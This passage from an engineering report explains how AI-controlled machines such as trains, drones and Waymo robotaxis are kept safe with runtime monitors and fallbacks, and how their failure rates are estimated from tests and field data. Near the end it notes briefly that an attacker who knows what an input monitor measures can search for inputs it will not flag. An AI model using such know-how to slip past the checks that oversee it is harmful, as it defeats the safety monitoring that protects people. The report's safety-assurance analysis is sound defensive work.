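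Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who supports the programme, replied that every branch of engineering already works from precise models. Handbooks give equations for gears, springs and bearings, and measured values for materials and lubricants. These models combine physics with experiments, and the better engineers understand the physics, the fewer experiments they need. Even without any physics, experiments can support a probabilistic guarantee if the conditions of use match those of the tests. The accuracy a model needs depends on who might exploit its errors. A rough model may be enough against ordinary people, but a capable AI would look for those errors.

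Omohundro's example of such a gap is Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. An attacker who repeatedly reads certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells that the program never touched. Any proof about that program relied on memory keeping what the program stores. Omohundro proposes modelling the chip's electrical behaviour as well, and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns.

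Dickson has the stronger argument about the word "guarantee". Proven-in-use arguments often fail to meet Omohundro's condition that use must match the tests, and Rowhammer shows that people can overlook an assumption until somebody breaks it. But Omohundro is right that a conditional limit on harm can be worth having. The speed computer on the example train relies on one. Its braking calculation is only as good as the model of the brakes, but engineers can measure brakes. Engineers have no comparable model of how people behave near a railway line or how they appear in camera images.

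Some gaps in a model can be covered without a deeper model. The coded processor on the Paris trains detects nearly all accidental bit flips without a model of their causes, and cuts the power to its outputs when it detects one.

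## Can conventional software keep a learned controller safe?

Even if nobody can prove that a learned controller is safe, its makers can let it act under supervision. A separate conventional program, called a runtime monitor, checks the controller while it runs and hands control to a simple fallback, such as the brakes, if the machine gets too close to danger. The case for safety then depends mostly on the monitor and the fallback, and engineers can certify both in the same way as the train's speed computer. This works well when the monitor can measure the danger directly, as with speed or altitude, but much less well when it has to recognise a person.

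### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simpler controller that is safe but less capable, and a monitor that switches control between them. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". Its original purpose, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), was to try out complex new controllers on critical machines without endangering anyone. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues.

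Aviation has a standard for safely bounding the behaviour of an uncertified controller, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as the active version. It replaced the first edition from 2017. The standard is meant for unmanned aircraft, but parts of it may also suit aircraft with pilots. The uncertified controller can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or even a human pilot.

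The monitor's certification must be as strict as the controller's would have been. Nagarajan and colleagues say that if the controller's job is critical enough to require Level A, the strictest level for aircraft software, the monitor and fallback need Level A too. The advantage is that they can be small programs whose requirements someone can write down. The manufacturer can also change the controller later with little new certification work, which matters for a network that developers keep retraining. ASTM warns designers not to use a monitor as a substitute for good controller design.

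### One control cycle

Suppose a learned program drives the example train by choosing how much power or braking to apply, and the speed computer serves as its monitor. In the ASTM design, each control cycle has five steps:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data. It rejects impossible readings, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares related measurements with each other.
2. The learned program proposes a command, such as more power.
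3. The monitor checks whether the command, or the way the train is already moving, exceeds a trigger threshold.
4. A switch sends the learned program's command to the motors if the threshold is not exceeded. Otherwise it sends the fallback's command, which here is to brake.
5. Once the train is back within the threshold, the monitor may return control to the learned program.

Designers have to prevent the last two steps from alternating rapidly, which engineers call chattering. One way is to return control only when the train is well inside the threshold.

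The trigger threshold must be set some distance inside the outer bounds, which the machine must never cross. Exceeding the threshold activates the fallback, but crossing the outer bounds means the whole arrangement has failed. ASTM also restricts the design to conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it. For example, braking to a halt is normally a good fallback for a train, but not if the train is on fire in a tunnel.

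### How early the monitor must act

Designers have to allow for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Suppose the train is travelling at 100 km/h towards a signal that it must not pass, and its emergency brakes reduce its speed by 0.7 metres per second every second. It then needs 551 metres to stop. But if it takes three seconds for the monitor to react and the brakes to take full effect, and the learned program applies full power during that time, the train needs much more:

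| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Three seconds of delay, while the train accelerates from 100 to 105 km/h | 86 m |
| Braking from 105 km/h | 612 m |
| Total | 698 m |

A monitor that waited until the signal was 551 metres away would let the train pass it by almost 150 metres. On wet rails, where the brakes might manage only 0.5 metres per second every second, the total would be 943 metres. (All these figures are invented.)

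A monitor that always assumes the rails are wet is safe, but on dry days it will brake about 250 metres too early. The more precisely engineers know when the fallback will still work, the more freedom they can give the learned program. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate a mobile robot's safe region for current conditions while it operates, and give the monitor several fallback controllers to choose from. The robots' control system remained safe when the researchers injected faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related method, in which the monitor predicts the machine's behaviour in each cycle and switches to a fallback if the prediction is unsafe. The prediction has to finish within the available computing time, or it adds further delay.

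### Multiplying two modest figures

Suppose the learned controller gives an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the rate of unsafe commands that get through is:

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is the upper limit of the SIL 4 band. Testing the complete system to that level would take about 34,200 years of failure-free running, but the two figures can each be tested in practice. Ten trains could demonstrate the controller's rate of unsafe commands, with 95% confidence, by running continuously for about four months without one. To demonstrate the monitor's miss rate, the monitor would have to catch every one of about 30,000 simulated unsafe commands.

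Now suppose that 1% of unsafe commands come from a condition that also blinds the monitor, such as a fault in a speed sensor that both programs use:

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁶ per hour

The resulting failure rate is a hundred times higher, just as shared causes make the calculated failure rates for duplicated hardware too low. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because even if it caught all the other 99% of failures, the rate would still be 10⁻⁶.

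Staying close to 10⁻⁸ requires that no more than about one unsafe command in 10,000 share a cause with a failure of the monitor. As with duplicated computers, counting failures cannot confirm a proportion this small in any practical time. Simulating unsafe commands doesn't help, because it doesn't show what causes real ones. Designers therefore have to justify the monitor's independence in other ways, such as by giving it its own sensors and power supply.

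A very simple monitor's program may also have no faults, in which case Littlewood and Rushby's argument about possibly perfect software applies. But even a perfect program will give the wrong answer if its speed reading is wrong. The fallback can fail too. If the emergency brakes fail in one out of 1,000 interventions, this alone adds 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

### The cost of false alarms

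A monitor that checks the train ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the train will make a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. Since the learned program gives an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, the train will make about 360 needless stops for every justified one.

On a railway with 100 trains that each run 18 hours a day, this means about 65 needless stops a day. If each stop delays a train by ten minutes, that adds up to almost 11 hours of delay a day. Hard braking can also injure standing passengers. To limit the whole railway to one needless stop a week, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 450 million checks.

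ASTM does not set a maximum false-alarm rate but expects designers to specify one. They can reduce false alarms by moving the threshold closer to the outer bounds, which leaves less margin for error. They can also require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but a train at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres for every second of waiting.

### Measurements the monitor can trust

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16 fighters is a monitor with a long service record, although it supervises a human pilot rather than a learned controller. It lets the pilot fly until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft up and returns control once it is clear of the terrain. ASTM uses this kind of system as an example and treats the pilot as the uncertified component, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented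 or lose consciousness.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Popular Science describes two cases in which the pilot had passed out. In one, the system took over at about 2,600 feet. These saves are convincing because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The number of saves doesn't measure how often the system intervened needlessly, although Air Combat Command says it is required to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, but the laboratory is assessing its own technology.

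Failures of Auto GCAS and of the pilot are also close to independent, as the multiplication requires. The forces that make a pilot pass out do not affect the aircraft's measurement of its own position, so the monitor rarely fails when the pilot does.

The Air Force has also put AI in control of a test aircraft, the X-62 VISTA. Kohler, of the 412th Test Wing, reports that in April 2026 AI agents used live infrared data to direct the aircraft towards an airborne target. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. ExecutiveGov says the trials showed that the aircraft could follow AI commands without exceeding operational limits its users had set. Edwards Air Force Base reports that in earlier machine-learning trials, safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to.

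These trials show that the design is practical, but they are too small to establish a failure rate. Even if all 27 intercepts were safe, they would show only that fewer than about one in nine is unsafe. If a safety pilot never has to intervene, the trial does not show how reliably that pilot would catch a dangerous command.

### When the monitor has to recognise a person

If the example train's network misses a person on the track, the speed computer detects no fault, because the train is within the speed limit. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains this problem in terms of world models. A machine needs a local model of what is around it and a domain model of how those things behave. For the train, the local model might contain a person 600 metres ahead, and the domain model would predict how far the train will travel before it stops.

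Conventional software can check a proposed action against the domain model and the local model, and people can write the domain model. But if a neural network builds the local model and leaves out a person on the track, the software will calculate that the train can continue. The calculation will be correct for the model it was given, but the model will wrongly show a clear track.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish machines whose monitors need AI from those whose monitors do not. A drone that must stay inside a set volume of air can have a monitor without AI, because ordinary navigation equipment can locate it. The same is true of many robots that must stay inside a "virtual cage". A self-driving car on a public road needs a monitor that uses AI. Designers can sometimes remove that need by changing the machine's task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated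 track, like a driverless metro.

### A monitor that detects objects without AI

A monitor can also use a simpler kind of perception. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, whose authors include Sha, use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric algorithm that involves no learning. If the sensor works properly, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle when:

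height ≥ *k* × distance + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres, the monitor is guaranteed to detect a person 1.7 metres tall at up to 150 metres. With the brakes and delays from the earlier example, the train could travel at only about 40 km/h to be able to stop within that distance. For someone lying on the track, 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed distance is ten metres, and the train would have to move at walking pace. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

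The algorithm detects that something is there but not what it is, so the monitor may brake for harmless objects. Bansal and colleagues measured the cost in a driving simulator. They made a learned driving program ignore an obstacle and ran each combination ten times:

| Design | Runs with a crash, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
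| With the lidar monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a lidar monitor that also uses learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The third design breaks the usual rule that a monitor must not rely on uncertified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, and because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither result is an input to the other. In their simulated car, however, the same network and sensors produce both results, so low sun could make both wrong. Their formulas show that if both are wrong, an accident can be more likely than with the plain lidar monitor.

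Another of their changes is easier to defend because it doesn't require trusting the planning software's new route. Before braking, the monitor sends the obstacle's location to the planning software, which can propose a new route. The monitor checks that route, and the car brakes if the route fails the check. With a different simulator and planner, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

### Can one learned system check another?

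Two learned systems with different sensors and training data will probably miss fewer people than one. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but, like the nuclear regulators, do not accept multiplying the two failure probabilities. They give the example of a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a driverless taxi, which might cause both systems to fail and which they doubt any test set included. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because new rare situations keep appearing.

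They would instead use the second learned system as a middle layer. Nuclear plants have a similar layer, which corrects small deviations before an emergency shutdown is needed. Suppose a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box that the car can drive over. A simple emergency system would brake hard at the last moment, but a cautious middle layer could change lanes earlier. The safety claim still depends on the emergency system. The middle layer only has to make emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, a much more modest claim that developers can test.

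Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several conventional monitors, each for a narrow set of conditions. A monitor for dense traffic might use radar and emergency braking. One for motorways might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce the car's speed. Another component would have to recognise the conditions and choose the right monitor, and it would also need certification.

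### Disagreement about perception

Some engineers think the monitor's task is easier than this argument suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby report the view that a last-second monitor does not need to interpret the situation, because it can do little except brake or swerve. The 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian lends some support to this view. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that detected only that something was in the way might have braked in time.

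Bloomfield and Rushby reply that emergency braking does not prevent every kind of accident. One US study of accidents with human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, and driverless taxis in San Francisco have obstructed emergency services without hitting anything. Braking is nearly always the right response for a train, which cannot swerve, but at 100 km/h it must begin about 700 metres before the obstacle, where simple sensors may not detect a person at all.

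Other researchers try to make the learned perception itself trustworthy by listing the hazards and collecting training data for each. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this as good practice but do not think it can yet justify a strong safety claim. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge governments to require or reward external monitoring in high-risk uses. They want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". But they accept that a monitor for perception may itself need AI, so the two aims are hard to separate for the obstacle detector.

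Christian Agrell, who directs the AI research programme at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, takes a similar position in a September 2026 opinion piece for Digi.no, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failure"). He argues that industry cannot wait for AI to become faultless or fully predictable, and that waiting has its own drawbacks. He says engineers should ask what can go wrong in a particular task, then add barriers such as independent monitoring, fixed limits and human review of critical decisions. According to Agrell, autonomous and remotely operated ships already follow this principle, since they must be able to reach a safe state if an important function fails.

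Agrell's example is a ship whose control system wrongly interprets its surroundings and sets a course that makes a collision more likely. If the danger is a charted rock, a monitor with a reliable position and an accurate chart can catch the mistake. If the danger is another vessel, the monitor has to detect that vessel on its own. Radar can detect a large ship without AI, but a kayak is much harder to detect.

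## What do the records of AI-driven vehicles show, and do they carry over to new conditions?

The largest field record of AI in control of a physical machine belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

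| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from applying the Poisson formula to those counts, as if the human rate were known exactly.)

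These differences are far too large to be luck, but the human crash rates are less certain than the intervals suggest. Waymo calculates them from police crash records and traffic counts, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the number of human injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those two comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

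The method comes from journal papers by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

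### Checks by other researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, handled unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and its injury-crash rate was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

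The two methods give similar overall reductions in injury crashes but different rates. Waymo reports 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own vehicles, while the IIHS figures are 1.49 and 0.28. The choice of method matters more for a single city. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo's human rate there is five times the IIHS rate, partly because Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts, whereas the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area.

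Empty cars complicate both studies because they have fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless crashes from every operator that reports to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Among crashes above a set severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

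This objection weakens the injury comparison but does not overturn it. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Whether the car is occupied also doesn't affect whether it hits a pedestrian.

Waymo's cars also had fewer insurance claims than other recent cars, which addresses the possible objection that they are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than recent cars with modern driver assistance.

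All of the crash studies depend on what operators report. Jang found 241 crashes with a recorded injury, but in 18 of them the operator's written description did not mention the injury. Researchers who judge severity from those descriptions alone will miss some serious crashes. Companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo for this reason.

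### How many miles to show fewer deaths?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They concluded that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, so test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their figure for the easiest case, a record with no deaths at all. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes:

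3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. But the figure applies only if nobody has died, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance on similar roads. With so few expected, one or two crashes more or fewer would change the conclusion.

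Once deaths occur, the required distance grows quickly. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes RAND's calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 400 years. One engineer asked why anyone would use only 100 cars, and pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. Waymo added about 92 million miles in its four oldest areas in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would reach 8.8 billion in about 46 years.

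RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to show a 20% improvement over human drivers. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. A large improvement also takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a small one, and Waymo's cars long ago drove enough miles to demonstrate a large improvement in injuries.

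### Safer than people, but far from one in a billion

At an assumed average of 25 mph, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even if a particular kind of failure had never happened in that time, the zero-failure formula would limit its rate only to:

3 ÷ 11 million hours ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

Showing that a failure's rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours, or 75 billion miles, of driving without that failure. At the pace of early 2026, that much driving would take about 400 years.

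"Safer than human drivers" is a much easier claim to support because human drivers crash often. Waymo puts the rate of serious crashes by human drivers at 0.21 per million miles, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A car a thousand times safer would still have about five serious crashes per billion hours.

The two claims also count different things. Waymo counts crashes, including those where another driver hit a stationary Waymo. A failure-rate target counts dangerous failures of the equipment, most of which harm nobody. Teoh and colleagues provide a rough bridge between the two, since they judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes. Ten crashes in about 2 million hours is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 5,000 times the aviation limit. (No standard requires a car's driving decisions to meet that limit.)

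The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a system "safe", but they defend the comparison because it measures systems against how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

Human drivers are also the most likely benchmark for the obstacle detector on the example train. Collecting the evidence would be slow, though, because a train may run for weeks without meeting anyone on the track, whereas a robotaxi in San Francisco meets pedestrians all day.

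### Simulating the rare dangers

Simulation can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur in service. The results then need correcting, or the machine will look much worse than it is. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Each simulated failure gets a weight:

weight = how often the situation occurs in service ÷ how often it occurs in the simulation

Suppose one in 100,000 of the train's encounters with an obstacle involves a person in thick fog, and the detector misses one in 50 of these people. If it misses nothing else, it misses one obstacle in 5 million (2 × 10⁻⁷). A simulator that produced each kind of encounter as often as it occurs in real operation would need 500 million encounters to produce 100 misses.

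Now suppose the engineers put a person in fog in half of only 10,000 simulated encounters. They can expect 100 misses among the 5,000 foggy ones. Each has a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.00002, which gives:

100 × 0.00002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁷

This estimate is correct and takes one 50,000th of the work, but only if the detector never fails in ordinary encounters. An ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2, so a single miss among the other 5,000 would raise the estimate to 2 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times higher. Even with no misses, those 5,000 encounters would show only that the detector misses fewer than about one ordinary obstacle in 1,700. Oversampling reduces the work of measuring only those dangers that someone thought to oversample.

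Errors in the simulator also carry over into the estimate. If real fog hides people better than simulated fog, and the detector misses one in five, the true risk is ten times the calculated one. If fog is also three times as common as the engineers assumed, the true risk is thirty times the calculated one. Running more simulations will not reveal either mistake. Engineers have to compare the simulated images with real ones, and real images of people on foggy railway lines are scarce.

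In a published simulation study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid many of the mistakes that kill people. The results cannot be converted into a crash rate, because the sample contains only situations that a human driver handled badly. The software might also crash in situations that people handle well, which reconstructions of human crashes would not include.

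### Two recalls in 2026

Waymo's cars have had trouble with flooded roads, which most people would recognise as dangerous. During heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, an empty car drove onto a flooded road and the water swept it into a creek. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that crews recovered it four days later, and that another empty Waymo had become stuck in high water in the same city on 4 April. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars that ran the software. According to the recall report, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software could let a car on a faster road slow down and then drive into standing water.

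In June, Waymo recalled its cars again, nearly 3,900 of them, because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). Cars had driven past signs showing that the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026), and service on ordinary streets continued as normal.

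The crash statistics were correct for the driving they covered, but they would have given almost no warning of either problem because the failures occurred mostly outside it. The statistics cover five areas, which do not include San Antonio, and they leave out freeways. A flooded car with nobody inside would not have counted as an injury crash even in Phoenix.

Both were systematic failures. NHTSA estimated that all the cars in the flood recall had the defect, because they all ran the same software. A storm can therefore affect every robotaxi in a city on the same afternoon. Human drivers also drive into floods, but they decide separately, and one driver may stop after seeing another get stuck. Counting each mile as a separate test overstates the evidence about such events. For example, a million miles driven in Phoenix during one dry month don't test how the cars handle flooding.

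### New cities and new software

Some evidence suggests that Waymo's record carries over to similar places. Its injury crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while its estimates for human drivers range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If the software had adapted to only one city, its results would probably vary more. The percentage reductions carry over less well because they also depend on how people drive in each area. The reduction in Los Angeles is only 65%, partly because the human rate there is much lower than in San Francisco.

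Waymo's next expansions involve larger changes in conditions. In blog posts from July to September 2026, Waymo announced driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, tests on freeways in Dallas, and a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. It also plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore. Waymo says that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its own data nor the human comparison includes driving in snow. Denver gets a lot of snow, and cars in London and Singapore drive on the left.

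Engineers call a change like this a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a system receives in service no longer follow the distribution of those in its training or tests. A failure probability is an average over an operational profile, so it has to be recalculated when the profile changes. Suppose a car fails on one in 1,000 snowy trips and one in a million dry trips. In a city where it snows on one trip in 10,000, snow raises the car's overall risk of failure by only a tenth. In a city where it snows on one trip in 20, snow makes the same car's overall risk about 50 times higher.

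Software updates cause the opposite problem, because the system changes while the conditions stay the same. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo changed its weather controls and maps on the same day. All of the affected cars had an interim software update by then, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. That was impressively fast, and no manufacturer of privately owned cars could have matched it by calling them in to garages. But under the rule Littlewood recommends for corrected software, these changes also restarted the count of failure-free hours.

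Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. It argues that researchers often pool different versions of a safety technology, that recent miles dominate the total, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for measuring whether the cars have reduced injuries so far, but it provides much less evidence about the next release. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 15 million miles, or 600,000 hours. A month without a particular failure would only put an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour on its rate. Confidence in a new version therefore has to come mainly from tests before its release and from knowing what changed.

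### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A machine can also check for distribution shift while it runs. SafeML is a family of methods that compare live inputs with the training data and flag a network's answer as unreliable if the difference is too large. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues apply SafeML to a network that reads speed-limit signs for a line of vehicles following each other closely.

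Their version measures the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount that values must move to turn one distribution into another. If three training pixels have brightness values of 100, 110 and 120 and three live ones have 60, 70 and 80, each value has to move by 40, so the distance is 40. The monitor then draws many random samples from the training data and, for each of the three colour channels, counts how many are at least as far from the full training set as the live image is. It flags the image if fewer than 1% are in any channel.

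A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain pieces of evidence, takes in the flag along with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle in front and the quality of its sensors. It then selects one of six states, from normal operation to a fallback that no longer relies on the network that reads signs.

A 1% threshold produces many false alarms. At ten images a second, it would flag at least 360 images an hour even if nothing had changed. Successive images are alike, so the alarms would tend to come in bursts. That many false alarms may be tolerable if the fallback is a simpler kind of cruise control, but would not be on a train whose only fallback is to brake.

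The monitor can also miss dangerous inputs that resemble ordinary ones. A person in grey clothing lying on grey ballast, for example, hardly changes the colours of an image. Detecting a hazard isn't always enough, either. In San Antonio, Waymo's car slowed down for the water, so it had apparently detected something, but it wrongly kept going. A monitor that reported an unusual road surface would have helped only if it had made the car stop.

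### One estimate for each situation

Developers can learn more from field data if they don't average it across situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as a foggy dawn or a clear day, and counts successes and failures separately for each. The data can come from running the network in shadow mode, as Bosch did on the Stuttgart commuter train.

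For a situation with *r* successes and *s* failures, they calculate:

estimated success rate = (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

The estimate starts at 50% and the uncertainty at 100%, and both change as data arrive. If the vehicle cannot identify which situation it is in, it divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% probability that a failure happened in rain and a 20% probability that it happened in dry weather, it adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry-weather count.

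They tried the method on a detector that looks for people in photographs of American roads:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.01% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 8% |

The first row looks precise, but it almost completely hides the result in the last row. Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data, but it supports a stronger conclusion. If the detector really found 65% of people in fog, it would find five or fewer out of 22 less than once in a thousand tries. The sample is too small to measure how badly the detector performs in fog, but large enough to show that it performs worse there, unless several of the 22 people came from the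 same image.

The drawback is that every situation needs its own evidence. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 detections without a miss. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight situations, which need about 24,000 detections. Ten conditions make 1,024 situations, which need about 3 million, and some combinations may never occur during the trial. The estimates also depend on assigning each result to the correct situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawn, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved.

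Shadow mode also needs something to check the network against. The test photographs had labels showing where the people were, but on a train in service, a miss is counted only if the driver or another sensor noticed the person. If the driver and the network both miss people in the dark, the record for night driving will show fewer misses than occurred.

### When someone chooses the input

All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to make the machine fail. An attacker who can control what the sensors receive can choose inputs regardless of how often they occur in the operational profile. A detector may have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per input in ordinary use, but that probability is close to 1 when an attacker has found an input that makes it fail and can present it.

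The risk then depends on whether such an input exists, how hard it is to find, whether anyone can produce it in front of a real camera, and whether anyone wants to. A driving record doesn't measure any of these factors. Hundreds of millions of uneventful miles may only mean that few people have tried an attack. An attack that works on one car will probably work on every car with the same software, so a few discoveries can harm many people.

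Monitors for unfamiliar inputs give limited protection against attacks. Arshadizadeh and colleagues list adversarial input among the reasons for their fallback, but an attacker who knows what the monitor measures can look for an input it won't flag. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because its weights reflect how often situations arise by chance, and an attacker creates them deliberately.

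A proof that covers every input in a set holds even for the worst input an attacker can pick from that set. Designers can also limit the damage by giving the monitor a sensor that the same attack would not fool, or by keeping the machine slow enough to stop within the distance a simple sensor can check. These measures can reduce the harm from an attack even if nobody can estimate how likely one is.

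## What do regulators accept for AI-controlled machines today?

As of late 2026, regulators control learned components mainly by limiting what they may do. A few rules also set numerical targets, but these apply to a whole vehicle or safety function, and developers must work out how to show that a neural network is good enough to meet them.

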